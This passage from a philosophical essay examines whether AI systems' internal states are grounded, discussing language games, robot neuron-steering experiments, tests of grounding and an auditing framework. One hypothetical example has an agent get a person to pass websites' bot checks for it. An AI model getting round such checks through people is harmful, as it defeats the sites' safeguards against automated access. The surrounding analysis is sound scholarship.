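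During the job, a failed test changes only the model's context. If developers later train the model on such results, the feedback can also help explain why some of its states persist. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested in 2023 that learning from the context might be enough for a temporary function, citing research on how it can work like a small round of training. This seems doubtful on the selection account. A failed test can explain why the agent tries another edit, but the model could already read test results before the test ran, so it's hard to see how that failure could have selected for this ability.

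Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, use software agents to argue that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. They define intelligence by four abilities: having motivation, predicting signals, understanding causes and learning from experience. Language models can predict signals without grounding. Ma and Narayanan argue that the other three abilities require it, because an agent has to distinguish better states from worse ones and find out what its own actions change. It can do this in any environment with consistent rules, including a purely digital one.

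Ma and Narayanan imagine an agent on a server that keeps its memory in files and writes programs to use as tools. Someone tells it to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It might sell bug fixes and data processing, compare what each earns per hour, and do more of whichever pays better. They concede that intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build, but they regard that difficulty as a practical obstacle.

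In their example, a person transfers money and gets past websites' bot checks at the agent's request, so the agent uses a body, though not its own. Their notion of grounding is also broader than reference. They define it in terms of things outside the symbols, but often use it to mean a source of values, such as people's ratings of chatbot answers. A rating can make one answer better than another without settling whether the model's states are about coconuts or about what raters like. Their argument supports the view that useful feedback doesn't require a body, but it doesn't show that a text-only model is grounded if it receives no feedback from anything outside it.

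### Robots that agree on words

Long before SayCan or software agents, the AI researcher Luc Steels built robots with both a body and lasting feedback. In one kind of *language game*, two robots look at the same coloured shapes. The speaker picks a shape, finds a feature that distinguishes it from the others, and produces a word for that feature, inventing one if necessary. The hearer points to the shape that its own associations suggest. If it points to the wrong one, the speaker points to the right one, and both robots adjust the strength of their associations. After many games, a group of robots can settle on a shared vocabulary that no programmer gave them.

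These games resemble Skyrms's signalling games, except that the robots must sort the world into states for themselves. In 2008 Steels announced that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. For a solution, he required robots that act without remote control once an experiment starts and that communicate using their own networks of objects, concepts and symbols.

Müller objects that communicative success in these experiments is defined from outside, by designers who decided what would count as success and chose the settings that produced it. He therefore asks for whom it is a success. He accepts that the robots partly model what communication does, but adds that "a model of lactation does not produce milk". He also separates an "easy" problem, how to reproduce the behaviour and function of meaning in a machine, from a "hard" one, how physics gives rise to meaning at all. He thinks the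 hard problem involves conscious experience, and that robot experiments do not address it. He considers the easy problem the one worth working on, and it is the one Steels was working on.

Müller is right that the robots didn't choose their standard, but frogs didn't choose the standard they evolved under either. Once the designers had chosen the robots' standard, the result of each game depended on which shape the hearer pointed to. Suppose the robots use "mopi" for red things, and a designer who hasn't checked the records believes it means "square". She is wrong about the word, and her belief doesn't affect the games. But when someone rates a chatbot's answer about Poland, the rater's belief about Poland determines the reward. So a standard can come from outside without involving an interpreter, although it may still leave out whatever enactivists think a living agent adds.

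### Training on recorded movements

Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote in 2026 that the most interesting models with bodies were now those whose training links perception, action and success, such as Gemini Robotics and the π-series. They argue that at least some internal states in these models persist because they help the system choose actions that produce a particular result. If so, these states meet the selection condition more directly than a chatbot's do, and an action-based account could use real movements to explain what they mean.

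How well this describes a particular model depends on its training. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text and fine-tune it to imitate recordings of expert robot movements, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025). During fine-tuning, a movement counts as correct if it matches the recording, whether or not the cup ends up on the shelf. In this respect, the robot model is like the network that predicts people's recorded lives. If every expert had gripped cups too low and dropped some, imitation would favour gripping them too low, just as pre-training would favour "Warsaw" even after Poland had moved its capital.

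A defender can reply that experts move the way they do because it works. If developers keep only recordings in which the task succeeded, success helps explain why the model's states persist. This reply seems fair, but defenders of chatbots say the same about accurate raters. The case would be stronger if the model were trained on the results of the robot's own attempts, as Ahn and colleagues trained their value functions.

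Häon and colleagues also investigated what internal states do in OpenVLA and two π₀ models, which, unlike Gemini Robotics, they could open and modify. They labelled neurons by the words they make more likely. After robot training, the models output only movements, but in π₀ the share of sampled neurons with a recognisable theme, such as speed or direction, was about the same as before. The researchers then set groups of these neurons to a fixed activation.

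In simulation, changing neurons labelled "fast" made OpenVLA's arm move about 28 per cent further, on average, than changing neurons labelled "slow". When π₀-FAST controlled a real arm, changing "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin closer to the table, and changing "slow" neurons made its movements smaller in a task with a toy seal. Changing randomly chosen neurons had little effect, and putting words like "low" in the instruction had less effect than changing the labelled neurons.

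These results have limits. The "high" and "fast" neurons had no clear effect on the real-robot tasks. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unmodified model's movements, and the researchers compared these with what the modified versions would have done. They had also fine-tuned the model on their own recordings, in which they deliberately varied height and speed. But they hadn't labelled any recording "slow" or "low", so a state that the model acquired from words and pictures had apparently become connected to an arm's speed without anyone pairing the two.

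That connection could make the "slow" state an instruction to move slowly, much as the "hair" feature looked like an instruction to write about hair. In OpenVLA, changing "up" neurons in the late layers moved the arm much more than changing those in the early layers, which also fits this interpretation. None of this shows that a state is about the penguin. To show that, researchers would want to find a state that tracks where the penguin is and guides the hand towards it. They could move the penguin and see whether the state changes to match. They could also change the state as if the penguin were ten centimetres to the left and see whether the hand goes there, much as Li and colleagues changed the board state inside Othello-GPT.

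There is less evidence about objects, and it is less encouraging. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) cites a report that a fine-tuned π₀.₅'s performance collapsed on a real robot when objects moved. We would expect this from a model that had learned where the hand usually goes in a task instead of where the object is, but it could have another cause.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares how changes to the instruction affect the movement-generating part of two models, and finds that the models differ in how sensitive they are to the wording. In one of them, GR00T N1.7, how much the activations changed with words about direction was a poor guide to how much they affected the movement. A state could therefore change in response to "left" without doing much to send the arm left. Knowing that a system is a vision-language-action model is not enough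 to tell us whether it uses a state as the state's label suggests.

### Sensorimotor and enactive answers

Harnad agrees that a robot's words would be grounded if it could pick out and handle the things they refer to. But in the blog post *“Body Awareness”?* he calls this completely trivial at the scale of a toy. He also denies that anyone can ground a large language model from the top down by adding connections from its words to the world, which is roughly what vision-language-action models attempt.

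The "slow" neurons suggest that some connection can form this way. Harnad could answer that changing an arm's speed isn't the same as recognising slow things, and that moving soft toys is very far from passing his robot test, T3. That answer is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that a larger model with broader training could do better.

On O'Regan and Noë's account, we should ask whether the model has mastered how its input changes as it moves. PaLM had no such input. A vision-language-action model does, but if it is trained only by imitation, it learns how its input changes from movements that others chose. In Pezzulo and colleagues' terms, it has watched without intervening. A software agent does intervene, and it can learn that deleting a line changes what it reads next, but only by reading text.

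Enactivists would say all three arrangements lack something more basic. According to Müller, Di Paolo objects that systems like Steels's have no desires and no life of their own, and that a life has to be precarious. The robot arm loses nothing if it drops the penguin, and better sensors or a larger set of recordings wouldn't change that.

### The part of an agent that carries the content

Once a model is part of a larger system, it's unclear which part has content. Coelho Mollo and Millière list several candidates: the language model, the temporary state of the whole system, a planning module, or the loop of actions and results over time. They suggest that a theory may have to treat the parts separately, because the parts have different histories and functions.

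Suppose a software agent finds on Monday that a payments program fails on 29 February, and writes this in a notes file. On Tuesday it starts with an empty context, reads the file and tests that date first. The information was stored overnight in the file, not in any activation. Any reader of English could understand the note, but it also has a use within the system, where Monday's run is the sender and Tuesday's is the receiver. Testing that date first is worthwhile only if the program does fail on it. The same language model may be running agents for thousands of other users at the time, and it would be odd to say that all of those agents have a belief about this program.

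Replacing one part at a time can show where a piece of information comes from. If we give the notes file to a different language model and it also tests 29 February first, the information is in the file. Ahn and colleagues did something similar with SayCan when they replaced PaLM with another language model, FLAN. Correct plans fell from 84 to 70 per cent overall. But on the 11 instructions that depended on the current situation, the number of correct plans stayed at seven, whereas leaving out the value functions had cut it to two. Eleven instructions are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results are what we would expect if the value functions carried the information about the current scene and the language model carried most of the information about what people want done after a spill.

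An error can belong to an agent as a whole rather than to one of its parts. Suppose a harness passes on only the first 100 lines of a test report, but a failure appears on line 140. The agent wrongly reports that every test passed. If the language model's state is about the lines it received, the state is correct and the mistake belongs to the agent as a whole. If the state is about the program, it is false as well. The example of the frog that snaps at a lead pellet raised the same question about what a state is about.

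Defenders of action-based accounts have a reason to choose the whole agent, because a language model by itself never picks up a sponge or runs a test. Defenders of accounts based on selection history will look first at whatever training shaped, usually the model's weights. But training didn't select Monday's note, which is new and may be the only one of its kind. Defenders of the selection account would have to say that if training favoured writing and reading notes because accurate ones helped agents finish their work, the note gets its function from the process that produced it.

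## What each test of grounding says about four systems

The note about 29 February is linked to a fault in a program and changes what the agent does, but training never selected it. Whether it counts as grounded therefore depends on the account. Six tests cover most of what the different accounts require:

- **Link.** Do causes connect the state to the thing it is supposed to be about? It passes if a chain of causes runs from the thing to the state, either directly or through other people's words. Kripke's account of names supports this test for words, and causal theories of content extend it to internal states.
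- **Information.** Does the state carry information about the thing and leave room for error? It passes if it is more likely to occur when some fact holds but can also occur when it doesn't. Informational accounts support this test.
- **Selection.** Did evolution, learning or training keep the state because it carried that information? It passes if the information helps explain why the state persisted. This is the test that teleosemantics supplies.
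- **Effect.** Does the state make a difference to behaviour? It passes if changing the state changes what the system does in the way its supposed content predicts. Success semantics supports this test, as do accounts on which a system must exploit a structural correspondence.
- **Loop.** Do the results of the system's actions come back to it? It passes if the system acts on the thing, receives the result and can then act differently. Interactivism and sensorimotor accounts support this test.
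- **Stakes.** Can things go well or badly for the system itself? It passes if the system has to keep itself going by its own activity and could fail. Enactivists require this for sense-making, though many of them don't think it gives internal states content.

*Understanding AI* (2024) also applies several criteria and treats each as a matter of degree. It concludes that language models have decent functional grounding, weak social grounding and indirect causal grounding. But rating a whole model, even by degree, can hide differences between its states. For example, an agent might have a well-grounded state about a failed test and a poorly grounded one about coconuts.

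The table therefore takes one state from each system: the bend of a thermostat's metal strip, the coconut pattern, an agent's state after it reads that a program has failed a test, and a robot's state for where a cup is. "Measured" covers experiments and anything we can check by inspecting the system. "Theory" means people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the verdict. "Untested" marks an expectation that an experiment could check.

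| Test | Thermostat (room temperature) | Text-only model after next-token training (coconuts) | Fine-tuned model with software tools (the failed test) | Vision-language-action robot (the cup) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Yes, direct (measured) | Yes, if a link through writers counts (theory) | Yes, through the test report (measured) | Yes, through the camera (measured) |
| Information | Yes (measured) | Yes for similar states (measured), but perhaps only about writing (theory) | Probably (untested) | Unclear (untested) |
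| Selection | Yes, if a designer's choice counts (theory) | Only if prediction selects for more than text (theory) | Yes, if training rewarded passing tests (theory) | Doubtful after imitation alone (theory) |
| Effect | Yes (measured) | Yes for some similar states (measured) | Probably (untested) | Yes for speed and height (measured), unclear for the cup (untested) |
| Loop | Yes (measured) | No (measured) | Yes (measured) | Yes, though its use of the feedback is unclear (untested) |
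| Stakes | No (theory) | No (theory) | No (theory) | No, unless a draining battery is enough (theory) |

The thermostat passes at least as many tests as any of the other systems, so the number of passes would be a poor measure of grounding. Someone who thinks one test matters most will also care little about the other results.

### The disputed verdicts

Nobody denies that coconuts influenced the people who wrote a language model's training text. The disagreement, which more measurements wouldn't resolve, is over whether that link is enough to ground the model's coconut pattern. Goldstein and Levinstein give two reasons to accept it: a causal chain can be long, and any causal theory already has to allow for many kinds of causal connection between thoughts and things. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) adds the example of Aristotle, to whom its author is connected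 only by historical texts and testimony. Cojocariu would answer that the coconut pattern still doesn't respond when anything happens to a coconut.

Measurement can partly settle the information test. Probes have recovered places and dates from the activations of text-only models. But the same activations also carry information about how people write, and a probe can't show which of the two a state is about. Even for the thermostat, we need some theory. If someone puts a lamp under it, the strip bends as it would in a warm room. We can measure the bend, but to call it an error we have to assume that the strip is supposed to respond to the room's temperature and not just its own.

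The selection row depends most on theory. In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate* function, which is to predict the next token, from any *ultimate* function it serves by doing so. Whether a token prediction succeeds depends only on text. But a model that predicts board game moves may have to learn the rules, and may then also have the function of predicting legal moves. They argue that this second function concerns something outside text, because pieces and positions aren't parts of language. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* reports that the philosopher Patrick Butlin doubted that outputs could be meaningful when the prediction task lies entirely within language.

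The case for selection is good for the agent if developers rewarded it for writing programs that passed their tests, but it covers only the kinds of thing that tests check. A robot trained to imitate recordings was rewarded for matching a movement rather than for reaching the cup.

### Loops that can't correct themselves

The thermostat passes the loop test easily. The strip bends, the heating goes off, the room cools and the strip straightens. But if someone has knocked the strip out of shape, the thermostat will hold the room at the wrong temperature, and nothing in it will detect the error.

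Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, explains what is missing. A system has *corrective control* over some subject if it can detect and repair new mistakes about it, which requires five things:

- Changes in the subject reach the system.
- The system can register a mismatch between the subject and its output.
- The check doesn't just repeat the error it is meant to catch.
- The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
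- The system can respond in time and in a way that improves matters.

Reynolds imagines a monitor that compares a thermometer with a separately calibrated standard and raises an alert whenever the thermometer drifts, but everyone ignores the alerts. This arrangement lacks only the ability to respond. The ordinary thermostat responds promptly but has no separate check, because its only measure of temperature is the strip that might be wrong.

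A software agent can have the same weakness as the thermostat. Suppose a user wants a program that adds interest once a year, but the agent thinks she means once a month. If the agent also writes the tests, the program will probably pass them all, whereas tests the user wrote would expose the mistake. The loop is closed whoever writes the tests, but only hers would provide an independent check.

Training a model on test results doesn't give the finished model this ability either. Reynolds points out that during such training, a mismatch does change what the model produces. After training ends, a change in the world can reach the model only by a new route, such as a search tool or a user's correction. In a chat without memory, that correction lasts only until the conversation ends.

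Reynolds argues that a system could refer to things and still be unable to catch its own mistakes about them, and so doesn't conclude that a model without corrective control has no content. Bickhard would disagree, because he makes error detection a condition of representation. The text-only model fails the loop test because of how it works, but what that failure implies about the coconut pattern depends on the theory.

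The robot's camera keeps returning new images, but a robot that has mostly memorised a movement will make little use of them.

For the stakes test, Di Paolo and Thompson's method of stopping one process at a time can show whether a robot is precarious in the way a cell is. No experiment of this kind will show whether precariousness has anything to do with what a state is about.

### An audit for grounding claims

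Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose a way to report such results without reducing them to one verdict. Their preprint, revised in October 2026, treats a system as something that turns symbols into internal states and then into interpretations. An auditor declares in advance what each symbol should mean and how to measure distance from that meaning:

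error for a symbol = distance between the system's interpretation and the declared meaning

The audit then covers six matters:

- **Authenticity** concerns where the machinery came from. In the weak sense, the parts that interpret symbols must belong to the system. In the strong sense, the system must also have acquired them through its own learning or evolution.
- **Preservation** is accuracy on single symbols.
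- **Correlational faithfulness** is accuracy on combinations of symbols.
- **Etiological faithfulness** requires that a particular mechanism contribute to the system's success now, and that training or some other process have kept the mechanism because of that contribution.
- **Robustness** is how little the interpretations move when someone disturbs the input or the internal states.
- **Compositionality** compares the interpretation of a combination with the result of combining the system's own interpretations of its parts. It also covers how often the system succeeds on combinations that it never met in training.

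Under the authenticity requirement, an auditor's work does not count as the system's. If a researcher trains a probe to read locations off a model's activations, for example, the probe is part of the measuring equipment, not the model. This requirement is much weaker than Taddeo and Floridi's ban on borrowed meaning, because learning from someone else's examples still counts as the system's own learning.

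### A navigator that fails one command

The main example is a small network that learned to move around a 10-by-10 plane. The word "RED" stands for a landmark at (8, 8) and "BLUE" for one at (2, 2). Each direction word stands for a step of length 1, so "RED NORTH" means (8, 9). Quigley and Maynard trained the network by rewarding it for ending near the target, with a bonus for ending within 0.5 of it. They trained it on the single words and on six of the eight combinations of a colour and a direction, leaving out "BLUE EAST" and "RED WEST".

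The network interpreted single words accurately, with a largest error of 0.098, for "WEST". Its errors on the six familiar combinations were all below 0.08. It also succeeded on "BLUE EAST", with an error of 0.318, but failed on "RED WEST", with an error of 0.580, just above the limit of 0.5.

Adding up the network's own interpretations of the two words would have worked:

RED + WEST = (8.034, 7.955) + (−1.077, −0.062) = (6.957, 7.893)

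This point is only 0.115 from the correct answer of (7, 8), whereas the network went to (7.518, 8.260). So the network erred by departing from the rule for combining the words, not by having learned either word poorly. Quigley and Maynard hypothesise that it had partly memorised the combinations it was trained on.

A second version, trained on the correct coordinates instead of rewards, succeeded on both new commands but still departed from addition by 0.458 on one and 0.334 on the other. Someone looking only at its success rate would have thought it had learned the rule.

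The network's measured robustness also depends on how an auditor tests it. When Quigley and Maynard disturbed the network's internal state by a fixed amount in 256 random directions, its output moved by 0.095 on average. The worst possible disturbance of the same size would move it by 0.840, which is more than enough to turn success into failure.

### Word vectors and two sets of ratings

Quigley and Maynard also tried the audit on word2vec, an older method that learns one fixed vector for each word by predicting which words occur near one another. The version they used covered about 44,000 words. They compared the vectors for some of these words with two sets of human ratings, one of how *related* two words are and one of how *similar* they are. "Coffee" and "cup", for instance, are closely related but not very similar.

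The same vectors had a correlation of 0.77 for relatedness and 0.48 for similarity, so the system's score depended on which aspect of meaning the auditor chose to test.

To represent a phrase, Quigley and Maynard added the vectors for its adjective and noun. Replacing the adjective with a synonym should move the phrase's vector least, an antonym should move it further, and an unrelated phrase should be furthest away. The vectors followed this order for 41 per cent of the phrases set aside for testing, and antonyms typically moved a phrase's vector slightly less than synonyms did. Quigley and Maynard had supplied the rule for adding vectors, so these figures don't show that word2vec itself can combine meanings.

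### Why the mechanism is still there

In both examples, Quigley and Maynard could show that a mechanism was doing something useful. They stopped the navigator from processing any word after the first. "RED NORTH" then took it to the red landmark, and all seven commands that had worked before now failed:

success with the mechanism − success without it = 7/8 − 0 = 0.875

The word2vec vectors agreed with people about which of two pairs of words was more related in 78.7 per cent of comparisons. Shuffling the vectors so that each word got a random one reduced agreement to 49.5 per cent, no better than guessing. The size of such an effect depends on what counts as the mechanism. Removing the ten directions along which the vectors vary most reduced agreement only to 74.3 per cent.

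None of this shows why training kept the mechanisms. The navigator received a reward for getting close to the target and more for getting within 0.5 of it, and either reward may explain why its ability to combine words persisted. Word2vec was trained to predict neighbouring words, not to match human ratings, so its agreement with people may be a by-product. An experiment on the finished system can't separate these possibilities, because the system would behave the same way whichever was true.

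To separate them, researchers would have to retrain the system under different conditions. Quigley and Maynard suggest rewarding a new navigator only for reaching the landmark, regardless of the direction in the command. They haven't run this experiment, and it wouldn't separate the reward for closeness from the bonus. They therefore leave the historical part of etiological faithfulness "uncertified" for both systems, which doesn't mean that the systems failed it.

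Fine-tuning a copy of a model without rewarding accuracy about coconuts has the same difficulty. Even if the coconut pattern survives in the copy, accuracy may have helped to keep it in the original, because two factors can both help to maintain a state when either would be enough alone.

Training also may not select anything. Natural selection works on a population in which some variants survive and others don't, whereas the usual training methods repeatedly calculate a small change to a single set of weights. Quigley and Maynard think that anyone who calls this selection has to explain what the variants are. Coelho Mollo and Millière have a partial answer, because some theories of content allow learning to confer functions without selection. They would still need to show what a particular state's function is, so the missing experiments would matter just as much.

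### The auditor's standard

Quigley and Maynard admit that a good result may show only that a system conforms to the meanings an analyst assigned. Its states may not really have those meanings. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, an auditor who has decided that its visual state means "food" will count the snap as an error, but one who has decided that it means "small dark thing" won't. Auditors can't use the audit itself to determine which meaning is correct.

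A program with a hand-written dictionary illustrates the limit. If it assigns each word the meaning the auditor intended and combines words by her rules, it will make no errors on single words or combinations, but it may still have no connection with anything the words refer to. The auditor would record that the builder designed the dictionary, so the program could pass only the weak authenticity test, but its perfect accuracy wouldn't count against it.

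The auditor also decides how much error to tolerate. All eight combinations would pass if the navigator had to end within 0.6 of the target, but both of the new ones would fail if the limit were 0.1. Quigley and Maynard want auditors to set and justify such limits before they see the results, but for the navigator they set one only for the mechanism's contribution. Most of the navigator's profile therefore describes results without a pass or fail verdict.

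The audit can still be useful. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and a model still answered "Warsaw," an auditor could score the answer against both the facts about Poland and what people write. The answer would be wrong by the first standard and right by the second. The report would then show the disagreement between the two philosophical camps, although the audit can't determine which standard is correct.

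### A test that both sides could accept

The best candidate combines the information and effect tests, like the experiments suggested for the robot with the toy penguin. Researchers would check whether the robot's state follows the cup, and then whether the robot's hand follows that state. Someone who thinks content comes from a connection to the world should welcome the first result, and someone who thinks it comes from action should welcome the second. Neither has to accept that passing both tests is all it takes for the state to be about the cup. A teleosemanticist will still ask about the state's history, and an enactivist will ask why the cup matters to the robot.

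The test is much harder to apply to a text-only model. To find out whether the coconut pattern follows coconuts or the word "coconut", we would have to change coconuts without changing the text. But the model receives only text, so such a change wouldn't affect it. Defenders of inherited reference won't regard this as a failure, since Luke's word "Peano" wouldn't pass such a test either and still refers to Peano. So the two sides could probably agree on the test for a robot or a software agent and still disagree about text-only models, which started the argument.

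Quigley and Maynard propose an experiment comparing a system that learns by matching images with captions to one that learns by acting. Both would have to interpret images equally accurately. Researchers would then give them the same task in the world and remove the cues that captions happen to provide. For example, if photographs captioned "cup" usually show kitchens, the researchers might put the cups in a garage. Quigley and Maynard predict that the mechanisms of the system that learned by acting will contribute more to success and depend less on such cues.

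If the prediction fails, advocates of action lose one reason to think that acting produces better representations. They could still hold that meaning consists in what a state lets a system do. Their opponents could likewise accept a successful prediction and say that acting is only a good way to learn about cups. Enactivists would object to the experiment's setup, because the audit starts with symbols someone has already picked out. They want to know how a creature first comes to distinguish anything in its surroundings, a question Quigley and Maynard leave for later work.
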